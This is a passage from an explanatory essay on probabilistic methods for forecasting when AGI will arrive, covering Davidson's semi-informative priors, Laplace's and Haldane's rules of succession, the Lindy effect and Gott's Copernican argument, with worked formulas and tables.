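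A comparison with two past transformations of work and society by technology suggested an upper limit of 1/130. The research group AI Impacts had found that a notable unsolved conjecture in mathematics had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year. Davidson called all of these arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

Davidson chose the number of virtual successes by asking how much failure should change a forecaster's mind. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 years pass without success. With 0.1 virtual successes, the chance drops to 1/600, which Davidson found far too large a change, because 50 failures aren't surprising if the chance is 1/100. With 10 virtual successes, it drops only to 1/105, which seemed too small a change. Davidson preferred values between 0.5 and 1.

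These figures are from 2021 and deliberately leave out evidence of progress. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only yearly news of the inputs to AI research and the fact that AGI hasn't arrived. This person doesn't know what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving or what AI researchers expect. Davidson combined yearly trials with the other kinds, reserved some weight for AGI being impossible, and reached a central estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

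If the years to the end of 2026 count as six more failures, the central case for yearly trials gives a probability of 1/370 for 2027 and 2.6% by 2036. These figures would be the same if AI had made no progress since 2020, so they are a starting point to combine with the evidence the calculation leaves out, rather than a current forecast.

### Does "first trial" mean anything?

In a sharp exchange in the comments on the LessWrong forum's copy of Epoch AI's guide, *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, one critic wrote that a "first trial" isn't clear-cut and has no sensible probability. The term does leave two choices unstated: how long a trial is and when the trials start.

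Laplace's rule has a serious problem, which is that its results depend on the chosen trial length. It gives the first trial a 50% chance of success whether a trial lasts a day or thirty years. The chance it gives of success within the first ten years of AI research is therefore 83% with two-year trials, 91% with one-year trials and 99% with monthly ones.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere defended Laplace's rule in the discussion under Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021). Sempere calculated that the chance of AGI between 2028 and 2036 is about 10% whether a trial is a day or a year, because the length of a trial stops mattering once enough time has passed. Davidson agreed, but pointed out that it stops mattering only once the rule assigns a high probability to AGI having already arrived.

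The semi-informative version avoids the problem because the forecaster chooses the length of a trial and the first-trial probability together. For example, we could require a 10% chance of AGI in the first 20 years. With one virtual success, S(n) is f/(f + n), so yearly trials need 180 virtual failures and monthly trials need 2,160. Since 2,160 is 12 times 180, the two forecasts agree at the end of every year. Both give a 6.2% chance of AGI by 2036 if it hasn't arrived by 2020.

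The start date is harder to pin down. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2% if the start date is 1956, 4.8% if it is 2000, and 2.3% if it is 1650. A start date of 5000 BC, which could be justified by saying people have tried to automate their work since then, gives 0.22%. But a year in the Bronze Age was a much worse opportunity to develop AGI than a year in the 1990s. Davidson weighted the earlier years by population, economic growth or technological progress, and found that the period from 5000 BC to 1956 was equivalent to only 139 to 220 modern years. The chance by 2036 is then about 3%.

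None of this affects whether AGI is certain, because an earlier start adds only a finite number of failures. The objection matters more for the precise dates, because the choice of 1/300 may already reflect the failures that the formula then counts again. Sempere suggested that people call AGI "highly ambitious" partly because decades of research haven't produced it. Davidson thought the description would have been fair in 1956, but accepted that knowing about the failures might have influenced the range, in which case the range is too low.

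### Is it reasonable to assume a constant chance?

The same critic on LessWrong made the more basic objection that if every trial has the same chance of success, researchers are no closer to AGI after fifty years of work than they were on the first day. The critic argued that with real inventions, the earliest attempts have practically no chance, and success becomes almost inevitable once the prerequisites are in place.

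Another commenter defended the model with the example of Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament. Edison tested thousands of plant materials, and each was like a lottery ticket. The carbonised cotton thread that worked would also have worked if he had tried it first. The critic replied that inventors in ancient Greece could have worked on electric light for centuries without success, and that dozens of bulb designs already existed when Edison started. The lottery model describes the final stage of the search, but a forecast of AGI has to cover the earlier stages too.

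The critic is right about the history, but the conclusion that AGI is certain still holds if its yearly chance starts near zero and then rises. Suppose the chance varies from year to year but never drops below some unknown floor q. Then S(n) is at most the average of (1 − q)^n, and by the earlier proof the probability that AGI never arrives is at most the prior probability that q is exactly zero. AGI is therefore certain unless it might be impossible or its yearly chance might fade towards zero.

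Davidson offers three replies to the objection about constant chances. Forecasters can start counting later, say in 1966, although the real chance would have risen gradually instead of jumping in that year. They can use a model that requires several tasks to be finished, and it gives similar answers after a few decades. Or they can drop the trials and treat the formula as a distribution over how much effort AGI will take. Davidson expects that other reasonable distributions with similar inputs would change the chance by 2036 by less than a factor of two, but admits that the argument for this isn't conclusive.

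Even if it is correct, it supports only the near-term figure. Suppose the yearly chance after n failures is 300/(300 + n)² instead of 1/(300 + n). Both formulas start at 1/300. Given no AGI by 2020, the new formula gives a 3.4% chance of AGI by 2036 instead of 4.2%. But its yearly chances have a finite sum, so the probability that AGI never arrives is 44% instead of zero.

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who reviewed the report for Davidson, gave reasons why the real chance might rise or fall. If AGI needs three breakthroughs, each one changes the odds of achieving the rest. A government might turn against AI research, or a country might attack a rival that seems close to AGI. Halpern thought such changes deserved more attention than the report gave them. A hostile government that lasts a decade would only delay AGI, but a permanent change that lowers the yearly chance enough could prevent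 it altogether.

Halpern also objected to expressing this much uncertainty as a single probability. We might give heads a 50% chance both for a coin we know to be fair and for a coin we know nothing about, although we should be much less confident about the second. Halpern would keep a set of priors with a weight on each, whereas Davidson averages them into one number. This matters for the claim that AGI is certain, because that claim depends on the forecaster assigning zero prior probability to p = 0. The 64 failures can barely test that assumption, since they are almost equally likely whether p is zero or one in a million.

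Davidson considers whether the framework assigns too high a probability to the coming of the Messiah or the discovery of the philosopher's stone. He answers that such events call for a lower first-trial probability, an earlier start date and more weight on impossibility. The first two changes only delay the discovery. If the prior is continuous and people keep looking, they are certain to find the philosopher's stone eventually, so there is a chance they never find it only if the prior puts some weight on impossibility.

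## Lindy-style reasoning about how long the wait will last

A forecaster can estimate how much longer a wait will last using only how long it has lasted so far, without choosing a first-trial probability. Under the Lindy effect, a book that has been in print for 300 years will probably outlast one that came out three years ago. The wait for AGI began in 1956, so the same reasoning gives an estimate of how much longer it will last.

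### From a delicatessen to a power law

The name comes from Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians met at night to discuss show business. Albert Goldman reported in a 1964 article that they believed a comedian has a fixed amount of material, so too much television shortens a career. This is close to the opposite of what the name means now. In 1982 the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot wrote that a person will, on average, produce as much work in the future as they have already produced. In 2012 the writer Nassim Taleb extended the idea to everything without a natural limit on its lifespan. By this reasoning, a book that has been in print for forty years will on average stay in print for another forty, and if it lasts ten more years, the expected remaining time rises to fifty.

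In *Lindy's Law*, Eliazar (2017) connected the effect to Pareto's law, in which the probability of survival falls as a power of time. Ord builds on Eliazar's results to distinguish two versions of the effect. In the mean version, the expected remaining life always equals the present age. In the median version, a thing always has an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has.

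Let t₀ be an age that the thing has already reached. The median version requires survival to halve each time the age doubles, and S(t) = t₀/t does this. For the mean version, try S(t) = (t₀/t)². The expected remaining life at age t is the area under the curve from t onwards, divided by S(t):

(t₀²/t) / (t₀²/t²) = t

| | Median version | Mean version |
|---|---|---|
| Survival probability | t₀/t | (t₀/t)² |
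| Hazard rate | 1/t | 2/t |
| Median remaining life at age t | t | 0.41t |
| Mean remaining life at age t | infinite | t |

The two versions can't both be true of the same thing, but both have a hazard rate proportional to 1/t. Each doubling of the age adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the cumulative hazard in the median version and twice that in the mean version. Because the age can keep doubling without limit, the cumulative hazard is infinite in both versions, and the event is certain to happen eventually.

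*The Median Residual Lifetime*, which uses the durations of strikes as its example, states that only a slightly shifted Pareto distribution has a median remaining life that rises linearly with age. This result needs an extra condition, because the median remaining life also stays equal to the age if the hazard rate fluctuates around 1/t and repeats the same pattern each time the age doubles. The event is still certain to happen eventually, since each doubling adds 0.69 to the cumulative hazard.

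The infinite mean in the median version comes entirely from extremely long waits. For something 70 years old, the mean remaining life would be about 670 years if an outside event ended every case at a million years, and about 1,150 years if the cut-off were a billion years. The median would be 70 years in both cases. Ord warns that such means depend on durations far beyond any data, and that an unforeseen process might cut those durations short.

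### Growing tougher, or turning out to have been tough

Taleb explains the Lindy effect by saying that things become more robust as they survive shocks. Ord shows that the effect can also appear when a thing never changes, because the observer learns how robust it was all along.

Consider a radioactive atom with an unknown half-life. Its hazard rate k is constant, and an observer treats all values of k from 0 to K as equally likely. The observer's survival probability is the average of exp(−kt) over those values:

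S(t) = (1 − exp(−Kt))/(Kt)

This soon approaches 1/(Kt), so the observer's hazard rate approaches 1/t, much as in Laplace's rule. The rate falls even though the atom, like the gambler's slot machine, hasn't changed.

The effect can also appear in things that are wearing out. If a machine's hazard rate is kt, rising in proportion to its age, the same calculation gives the observer a hazard rate that approaches 2/t, as in the mean version. The observer's rate falls as the machine ages because its survival suggests that it was unusually well made. Ord finds that the effect disappears if the hazard rate rises exponentially, as it does in old people. It also fades if the observer is sure that k is above some positive value.

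The chance of AGI arriving in a given year would really be falling if researchers had used up the easy ideas and each new one took more work, but would only seem to be falling if AGI had been equally hard all along and forecasters were finding this out. Ord notes that close inspection or repeated experiments on a single object could tell these explanations apart, but the history of AI has happened only once.

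The explanations can differ on whether the event is certain to occur. It is certain if the hazard rate is an unknown constant with a continuous prior, as the previous section showed. But if the thing's own hazard rate falls as fast as 1/t², the thing may last forever, as in Ord's footnote, even when the scale of the hazard rate is uncertain. For example, if the hazard rate is k/t² from year 1, and k is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability that the event never occurs is 63% at the start and 96% if it hasn't occurred by year 10.

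### Gott's Copernican argument

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the median version by a different argument. In *A grim reckoning* (1997), he describes visiting the Berlin Wall on holiday in 1969, when it was eight years old. He had not come to see it go up or come down, so he assumed that his visit fell at a random moment in its existence. There was then a 50% chance that between a quarter and three quarters of the wall's life had passed. In that case, it would last for between a third of its current age and three times that age, or another 2⅔ to 24 years. The wall came down 20 years after his visit.

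In general, let x be the fraction of the total life that has already passed, and suppose that x is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The future is at least Y times as long as the past exactly when x is at most 1/(1 + Y), so

P(future ≥ Y × past) = 1/(1 + Y)

With Y = 1 this is one half, which is the median version. Gott named the argument after Copernicus because it assumes that the observer's position isn't special. He published it in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), using a 95% range from 1/39 of the past duration to 39 times the past duration.

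On the day the paper came out, 44 plays and musicals were open on and off Broadway, and Gott noted how long each had been running. Gott (2007) reports in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* that 40 had closed, all within the predicted limits. By 2016, according to Ord, 42 had closed, again all within the limits. Gott also checked the prediction for the 313 heads of state and government in power that day. It was right for 295 and wrong for 17, with one undecided. That is a success rate of 94.55% among the decided cases, assuming that none of those still in office would stay past the age of 100.

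### Why the tests can't reach the tail

These results are weaker evidence for a hazard rate of 1/t than they look, because the upper limits were so high that few cases could have exceeded them. *Cats* had been running for 3,885 days, so its upper limit was 415 years. After 14 years, only a play that had been open for less than about 131 days in May 1993 could have exceeded its limit. A leader who had served two years would have had to serve another 78 to reach the limit.

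In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), the physicist Carlton Caves calculated that Gott's rule gave *Cats*, still open in November 1999, a one in five chance of running for at least another 68.6 years. By Gott's figures, it closed 285 days later. One closure can't refute a one in five chance, but Caves's general complaint, that the rule ignores how fast tastes and casts change, is fair.

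A more serious problem is that the rule passes the same test on people, whose survival doesn't fall like 1/t. Gott calculated that 96% of everyone alive in 1993 would die within the 95% limits. Yet under the rule, Gott, then aged 46, had a one in three chance of living past 139. Ord explains that if we estimate every person's remaining life, in every year of their life, as equal to their age, half of the estimates are too high and half are too low, whatever the shape of the survival curve. The estimates are therefore calibrated overall, but they can be badly wrong for anyone whose age we know.

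To try to settle the matter, Caves had listed 24 dogs that belonged to members of his department and picked out the six that were over ten years old. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it wouldn't live to twice its age. By Gott's rule, Gott's expected gain from accepting all six bets was $3,000, but he declined. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, reports that all six dogs died before reaching twice their age, so he would have won every bet.

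Gott replied that the oldest dogs are special by definition, and that the formula should work for all 24 together or for one picked at random. Caves agrees that it works for a random dog of unknown age, but then we have no age to predict from. Once we know the age, the forecast depends on our prior beliefs about lifespans. Caves recommends Gott's rule only for things with no identifiable time scale. I think Caves is right here, because forecasting AGI means forecasting one particular wait, and we know how long it has lasted so far.

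No collection of finished cases could show whether the tail ever levels off. If one in a thousand plays or governments lasted forever, there would be a 70% chance that Gott's 357 cases included none of them. If one was included, it would look like a case that hadn't ended yet.

Gott's argument assumes that the run will end. *Cats* advertised itself as "Now and Forever", and Gott replied that if it did run forever, nearly all of its audience would live more than a trillion years in the future, so seeing it in 1993 would make us very special. Mathematically, the moments of an infinite run can't all be equally likely to be picked. The zero probability of an endless run therefore comes from how Gott set up the problem, and the plays and leaders provide no evidence for it.

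### Laplace's rule without trials

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, modify the rule of succession so that its result doesn't depend on trial length, and arrive at Gott's formula. In their example, a region has had no earthquake for ten years. The original rule gives a 2/3 chance of another ten years without one if the decade counts as a single trial, but 11/21, or about 52%, if it counts as ten yearly trials. With N trials in the decade, the chance is (N + 1)/(2N + 1), which approaches one half as the trials get shorter.

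Sevilla and Erdil take this limit. If nothing has happened in a time T, the chance that nothing happens in a further time t is

(1 + t/T)^(−1) = T/(T + t)

The units cancel, so it doesn't matter whether we count in days or decades. Setting Y = t/T gives Gott's formula exactly.

Sevilla and Erdil first tried a prior for the event's rate λ proportional to 1/λ, because its form stays the same when the units change. With no events on record, this prior formally gives a 100% chance that nothing will happen over any future period, however long. They call that absurd and add one virtual success, which makes the event certain to happen eventually. They note that the extra success has the same effect as assuming the observer arrives at a random moment, which explains the match with Gott.

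The switch from never to certain therefore comes from the virtual success, not from the data. In an appendix that derives the formula from simple computer programs, Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge assuming that a success will eventually come, and say that all succession rules assume this too. Without the assumption, the program that never outputs a success keeps gaining weight as failures accumulate.

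### Seventy years without AGI

At the end of 2026, the wait for AGI, counted from 1956, is 70 years long. In the median version, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/71, or 1.4%. The table compares this with the mean version and with Davidson's central case for yearly trials, updated for 70 failed trials.

| | Median version | Mean version | Davidson's central case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in 2027 | 1.4% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
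| Chance by the end of 2036 | 12.5% | 23% | 2.6% |
| Chance by the end of 2100 | 51% | 76% | 17% |
| Even odds by | 2096 | 2055 | 2395 |
| Probability of never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Davidson's central case is equivalent to applying the median version to a wait that has already lasted 369 years, because its first-trial probability of 1/300 has the same effect as 299 extra years of failure. Sevilla and Erdil accept that their rule is a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait, and they recommend Davidson's approach for such cases.

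Gott's 95% range for the remaining wait for AGI runs from 1.8 to 2,730 years. In his argument, a period ends either when the thing itself ends or when nobody is left to observe it. When he forecast in 1996 that the Chicago White Sox would win baseball's World Series before the year 5077, he added the condition that the team still existed. The even odds that the wait for AGI ends by 2096 include the chance that everyone waiting disappears before it arrives, so AGI may never arrive even if the wait is certain to end.

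### Are people who ask about AGI observing at a random moment?

Gott wouldn't use the formula at a wedding, because guests come to see the marriage begin and so don't arrive at a random point in it. People who ask about AGI because AI is advancing quickly may have the opposite problem, like tourists who visit the Berlin Wall because they have heard that crowds are about to tear it down. If interest rises as AGI gets closer, most people who ask are late in the wait, and Gott's formula overestimates the time remaining.

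The size of the error depends on how interest grows. If the number of people asking rises in proportion to the time since 1956, only a quarter of them ask in the first half of the wait. The chance that the remaining wait is at least Y times the wait so far is then 1/(1 + Y)². This is the mean version, which gives even odds that the wait ends by 2055.

If the number of people asking doubles every five years until AGI arrives, about half of everyone who ever asks does so in the last five years. The same reasoning then gives a 13% chance of AGI in the next year, and the same 13% a year later if AGI still hasn't come. The Lindy effect disappears because the 70 years hardly matter. But this calculation assumes that interest keeps growing until AGI arrives. If AGI never comes, interest could still double for decades without bringing the people asking any closer to it.

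Gott's reply to those who think recent discoveries make our time special is that people make discoveries, so centuries with many people have many discoveries. A randomly chosen person is likely to live in such a century. This explains why someone might find themselves surrounded by new technology, but it doesn't show that the people who ask about AGI are spread evenly over the wait for it.

Caves's condition also fails, since AI research has identifiable time scales, such as how quickly computing power and the abilities of AI systems grow. To predict how long a play will run, Caves would rather look at ticket sales and the balance sheet than at how long it has already run. Someone who asks about AGI because of recent progress already has similar information, and the 1.4% estimate is based on none of it.

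## The view that never deserves some probability from the start

Laplace's rule of succession makes an eventual exception certain, so it gives every universal law a probability of zero. This includes the law that every year will pass without AGI, meaning that AGI never arrives.

The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys found this kind of result "preposterous". Under the urn formula that Broad published in 1918, nobody could be reasonably sure that apple trees will always bear apples. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2017) describes how this complaint started the work on induction that Jeffreys did with the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch between 1919 and 1923. Zabell calculates that, after Laplace's 5,000 years of sunrises, the rule gives only a 56% chance that the sun will rise every day for the next 4,000 years.

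One reply is to accept such results. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan argued in 1838 that no finite experience gives any probability to a claim about all future time. Zabell calls this reply "stonewalling". Applied to AGI, it means insisting that no amount of failure could justify assigning even a 1% chance to AGI never arriving.

### A point mass at zero

Wrinch and Jeffreys instead gave the law itself a positive probability at the start. Let p again be the unknown chance of success on each trial. Their approach amounts to a *point mass at zero*, a positive prior probability that p is exactly zero. By the theorem on constant unknown chances, if p is constant, this is also the probability that the event never occurs, so the forecaster chooses that probability directly.

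In response to the concern that including the point mass assumes the conclusion, Zabell argues that leaving it out is no more neutral, because that means being certain that the law is false. Evidence can raise a prior probability of one in a million, but not one of zero.

### Haldane's rule

In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane turned this idea into a rule for predicting the next trial. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) reconstructs the rule from a prior that gives the law p = 0 a probability of one half and spreads the other half evenly over all values of p between 0 and 1.

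If the law is true, n failures in a row are certain. If it is false, their probability is 1/(n + 1), as under Laplace's rule. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the law after n failures is

½ / (½ + ½ × 1/(n + 1)) = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

Laplace's rule gives the same number for a single further failure. Here it is the probability that every future trial fails.

The next trial can succeed only if the law is false, which now has probability 1/(n + 2). Laplace's rule then applies and gives another factor of 1/(n + 2). The chance of success on the next trial is therefore

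1/(n + 2)²

These chances have a finite sum, so they leave a chance of never. To find it, write the chance of failure after m failures as

1 − 1/(m + 2)² = (m + 1)/(m + 2) × (m + 3)/(m + 2)

and multiply these terms from m = n up to some large M. Neighbouring fractions cancel, which leaves

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (M + 3)/(M + 2)

As M grows, the last factor tends to 1, so the product tends to (n + 1)/(n + 2), which equals the updated probability of the law. The yearly chances and the point mass therefore describe the same forecast.

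| Failures so far | Next trial succeeds, Laplace | Next trial succeeds, Haldane | Probability of never, Haldane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 0.69% | 91.7% |
| 100 | 0.98% | 0.0096% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 99.9% |

The difference is even clearer over many trials. After 10 failures, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance that the next 11 trials all fail, and Haldane's gives 96%.

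Haldane also allowed any prior weight k on the law. The probability of never after n failures is then (n + 1)k/(nk + 1), which tends to 100% however small k is, as long as it isn't zero. The chance of success on the next trial is

(1 − k)/((n + 2)(nk + 1))

Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that Haldane printed 1 instead of 1 − k in the numerator. The error is clear when k is 1, because the printed formula still gives an exception a nonzero probability even though the law is certain.

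Jeffreys proposed a similar rule in 1933 for finite populations. It gives a third of the prior to "never" (p = 0), a third to "always" (p = 1) and a third to the values in between. One failure rules out p = 1, and the rule then matches Haldane's. The weights at the extremes can be changed, and *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) describes Jeffreys setting aside a share 2k of the prior for the two together. With a quarter at each extreme and half in between, the chance of success after n ≥ 1 failures is 2/((n + 2)(n + 3)), and the probability of "never" is (n + 1)/(n + 3).

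The exponent of 2 in Haldane's rule comes from spreading probability evenly over the other values of p. With v virtual successes, the probability that p is above zero eventually falls like 1/n^v, and the chance of success if p is above zero falls like 1/n. The overall chance therefore falls like 1/n^(1+v), or 1/n^1.5 if v is 0.5. The very slow prior from the discussion of constant unknown chances, which gave a chance falling like 1/(n ln n), gives 1/(n ln² n) with a point mass at zero. All of these have a finite sum over n because the survival probability can't drop below the point mass.

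Haldane thought 1/n² was a more reasonable estimate than 1/n, and gave two examples of laws that might well hold without exception. One was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The other was that no hydrogen atom has an atomic weight between 1.9 and 2.1. The Cambridge Philosophical Society heard his paper on 7 December 1931. Within weeks, the chemist Harold Urey and two colleagues contradicted the second example by announcing the discovery of deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an atomic weight of about 2.01.

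Roughly one hydrogen atom in 6,400 is deuterium, so chemists had handled huge numbers of exceptions to the law without recognising them. Yet Haldane's rule counts every trial without a success as a real test of the law. Years in which researchers had no means of building AGI may likewise provide little evidence about whether anyone ever can.

### Davidson's weight on "AGI is impossible"

Haldane's rule is absurdly pessimistic when applied to AGI without changes. With one trial a year from 1956, the 70 failures to the end of 2026 would give a probability of 71/72, or 98.6%, that AGI never arrives. This is because the rule uses Laplace's assumption that AGI, if possible, has a 50% chance of arriving in the first year. Under that assumption, decades of failure would be very unlikely if AGI were possible, so they count as strong evidence that it is impossible.

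Davidson combines a point mass with the more modest first-trial probabilities of the semi-informative priors. The initial weight on "AGI is impossible" is 10% in the central and high estimates and 20% in the low one. To see what such a weight does, take 20%, a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success. If AGI is possible, the chance of n failures is 299/(299 + n), which is 82.4% for the 64 failures to the end of 2020. If AGI is impossible, the chance is 100%. The updated weight on impossibility is

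0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.824) = 23%

The weight rises by only three percentage points because 64 failures are unsurprising when the yearly chance is about 1/300. For any number of failures, the same calculation simplifies to

P(impossible after n failures) = (299 + n)/(1,495 + n)

This reaches 50% when n is 897, at the end of the year 2853. With an initial weight of 10%, reaching 50% would take 2,392 years of failure.

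The yearly chance is the probability that AGI is possible multiplied by the yearly chance if it is:

1,196/(1,495 + n) × 1/(300 + n)

Once n is much larger than 1,495, this is close to 1,196/n².

| Failures since 1956 | AGI impossible | Chance next year | Chance next year without the point mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.27% | 0.33% |
| 64 | 23% | 0.21% | 0.27% |
| 897 | 50% | 0.042% | 0.084% |
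| 10,000 | 90% | 0.0010% | 0.0097% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 0.000012% | 0.0010% |

Between 10,000 and 100,000 failures, the yearly chance falls by a factor of 86 with the point mass and by a factor of 10 without it. Over the first 100 years, however, the two forecasts fall at nearly the same rate, so a forecaster watching for a human lifetime would see hardly any sign of the 1/n² decline.

Davidson repeated the calculation for a range of first-trial probabilities:

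| First-trial probability | Weight on impossible in 2020, up from 20% | AGI by 2036 with that weight | AGI by 2036 with no weight on impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 21% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 1/200 | 25% | 4.3% | 5.7% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 7.9% | 12% |
| 1/20 | 52% | 7.7% | 16% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 5.9% | 18% |

With a point mass on AGI being impossible, a higher first-trial probability doesn't always raise the chance of AGI by 2036. That chance peaks at about 8%, when the first-trial probability is near 1/33, and then falls. A forecaster who started with 1/10 expected AGI within a decade or so, so after 64 failures the best remaining explanation is that AGI is impossible. With Laplace's 1/2, the probability that AGI is impossible would be 94%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be only 1.1%.

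### What the jump to 67% shows

Davidson finds such large updates implausible, and treats them as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20 and a weak reason to keep it below 1/100. It is legitimate to question an input because it leads to a conclusion that seems wrong, but the first-trial probability isn't the only input that could be wrong.

The forecaster with a first-trial probability of 1/10 considers only two possibilities, that AGI is fairly easy or that it is impossible. Suppose the forecaster also allows for AGI being hard, with initial weights of 20% on impossible, 40% on a first-trial probability of 1/10 and 40% on 1/1,000. After 64 failures, the weight on impossible rises to 32% and the weight on 1/1,000 rises to 60%. The failures now mainly raise the weight on AGI being hard, so the implausible jump disappears despite the large initial weight on 1/10. Davidson's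 argument therefore works against being confident in a high first-trial probability, but it is much weaker against giving one some weight.

The size of the update also depends on the kind of trial. In some models that count increases in computing power instead of years, the weight on impossibility rises from 20% to about 40%, according to a footnote in the Open Philanthropy edition of the report. These models had assigned a high probability to AGI arriving before 2020. In models that start counting late, few trials have failed, so the weight barely changes.

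According to another footnote, the table may exaggerate the effect on near-term forecasts. Davidson chose 1/300 partly because it gives a 25% chance of AGI within a century. If that 25% was already meant to account for the possibility that AGI never happens, then adding a 20% point mass on never requires raising the first-trial probability to about 1/220 to keep the chance within a century at 25%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 4.0%, close to the original 4.2%, but the probability of never still rises from zero to 20%.

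Haldane had a much firmer basis for a point mass in a problem from genetics. The plant *Primula sinensis* has 12 pairs of chromosomes of roughly equal size, so two genes picked at random have an 11/12 chance of being on different pairs. Offspring then show new combinations of the two traits at a rate of exactly one half, so Haldane gave that rate a probability of 11/12. A family of 400 seedlings with 160 new combinations would cut that probability to 2.8%.

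AGI has no equivalent of a chromosome count from which to estimate the probability of never, and Davidson set the 10% weight by intuition. Davidson raised it to allow for the chance that AGI is possible but needs so many independent breakthroughs that a century of work has practically no hope of success. For a forecast to 2036, it hardly matters whether AGI is impossible or merely thousands of years away. The difference matters a great deal for the probability of never, so the 10% shouldn't be read as Davidson's estimate that AGI will never arrive.

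### The argument from human brains

Human brains perform the cognitive tasks that the definition of AGI lists. Brains are physical objects, and they evolved without anyone understanding how they work. If physics allows one generally intelligent system, it would be strange for it to rule out every artificial one. On this argument, a chance of exactly zero is unjustified. A forecaster who fully accepts the argument must drop the point mass at zero, and AGI is then certain eventually if its yearly chance stays constant and research never ends.

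The argument is strong, but it doesn't quite prove that AGI is possible. Brains show that matter can do cognitive work at low cost, but not that computer programs can, which Davidson's definition of AGI requires. Davidson notes that most relevant experts consider AGI feasible in principle, but still assigns some probability to its being impossible.

In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI is impossible because nobody can perfectly model a system as complex as the human brain and nervous system. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) replies that they show at most that AGI is practically impossible with current mathematics. Other kinds of theory might be found, and a perfect model may not be necessary.

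If the reply is right, the point mass loses most of its support from this argument, because a limit of current mathematics makes the chance zero only for now. Alchemists had no chance of turning lead into gold by chemistry, however long they tried, but physicists can do it in particle accelerators. Someone who modelled alchemy with a constant chance of zero would have correctly predicted centuries of failed trials but wrongly concluded that nobody would ever turn lead into gold.

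For most people, the argument from brains should reduce the point mass on impossibility but not eliminate it. Suppose it leaves a weight of 1%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the 70 years of failure through 2026 raise this to only 1.2%, and impossibility reaches 50% after about 29,000 years of failure. The yearly chances still have a finite sum, but forecasts for the next few centuries would barely change. Each cognitive task that AI systems master is also evidence, and a reason to lower the weight on impossibility.

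### "Never built" is wider than "impossible"

A better reply to the argument from brains is that something possible may still never happen. Physics allows a full-size copy of the Great Pyramid on the Moon, but quite likely nobody will ever build one. Similarly, AGI could be possible and still never arrive, because of a permanent ban, human extinction or people giving up on building it, and the existence of brains is not evidence against any of these.

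The reply justifies a positive probability that the event never occurs, but not a point mass at zero, which describes a project that was hopeless from the first trial. If AGI is impossible, 70 years without it were certain, so those years are evidence for impossibility. But a ban in 2100 would have had no effect on research between 1956 and 2026, so the 70 failures don't make a ban more likely unless it depends on how hard AGI is.

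A forecaster who gives "never" a 20% chance should therefore ask how much of that 20% stands for impossibility. If all of it does, Davidson's rise to 23% is correct. If most of it stands for bans and disasters that have yet to happen, the failures so far don't justify that rise, and the forecaster needs to estimate separately how likely those events are in each future period.

### De Finetti and later replies

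The point mass also raises a philosophical question about what p, the chance of AGI in a given year, is. Nobody can observe p, so assigning a probability to its being exactly zero may seem meaningless.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti found a way around this in 1931. Suppose a forecaster judges only that the order of successes and failures doesn't matter, so that any two sequences with the same number of successes are equally likely. De Finetti called such sequences *exchangeable*. His representation theorem states that if the sequence can go on forever, the forecaster's probabilities are the same as if someone had drawn p from a distribution and then used that p for every trial. In particular,

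S(n) = ∫ (1 − p)^n dμ(p)

where μ is the distribution of p. A point mass at zero is then a way of describing beliefs about observable trials: the forecaster gives some probability to all of them failing.

The theorem permits a point mass at p = 0 but doesn't require one. After a long run of failures, almost any prior concentrates near p = 0, which Zabell regards as de Finetti's solution to the problem of why the future should resemble the past. This concentration doesn't settle whether p is exactly zero. Two forecasters can both treat the trials as exchangeable, agree that a success on the next trial is very unlikely, and still disagree completely about whether one will ever occur.

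De Finetti's p is the long-run frequency of success, and Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that a frequency of zero doesn't rule out exceptions. Prime numbers become so rare that their long-run frequency among the whole numbers is zero, but there are infinitely many of them. Because AGI needs to arrive only once, a forecaster who wants to give "never" some probability has to put it on the single sequence in which every trial fails. If the trials are exchangeable, putting it on p = 0 has the same effect, because each trial is then certain to fail. If research makes later years better opportunities than earlier ones, the trials aren't exchangeable, and a frequency of zero no longer guarantees that AGI never arrives.

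The philosophers W. E. Johnson and Rudolf Carnap tried to derive rules for the next observation without any prior over p. They assumed that the chance of seeing a given type next depends only on how often it has appeared and on the total number of observations. Their rules again gave every universal law a probability of zero, and critics objected as Jeffreys had objected to Laplace. In the 1960s and 1970s, Jaakko Hintikka and others let the chance also depend on how many different types had appeared so far. This restored the point masses, so a law keeps some probability while every observation is of the same type and loses it at the first exception.

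In *Confirming universal generalizations* (1996), Zabell showed that a much smaller change would have been enough. A version of Johnson's proof still works without the part of his assumption that rules out universal laws, so the zero probability came from that assumption rather than from the logic of induction.

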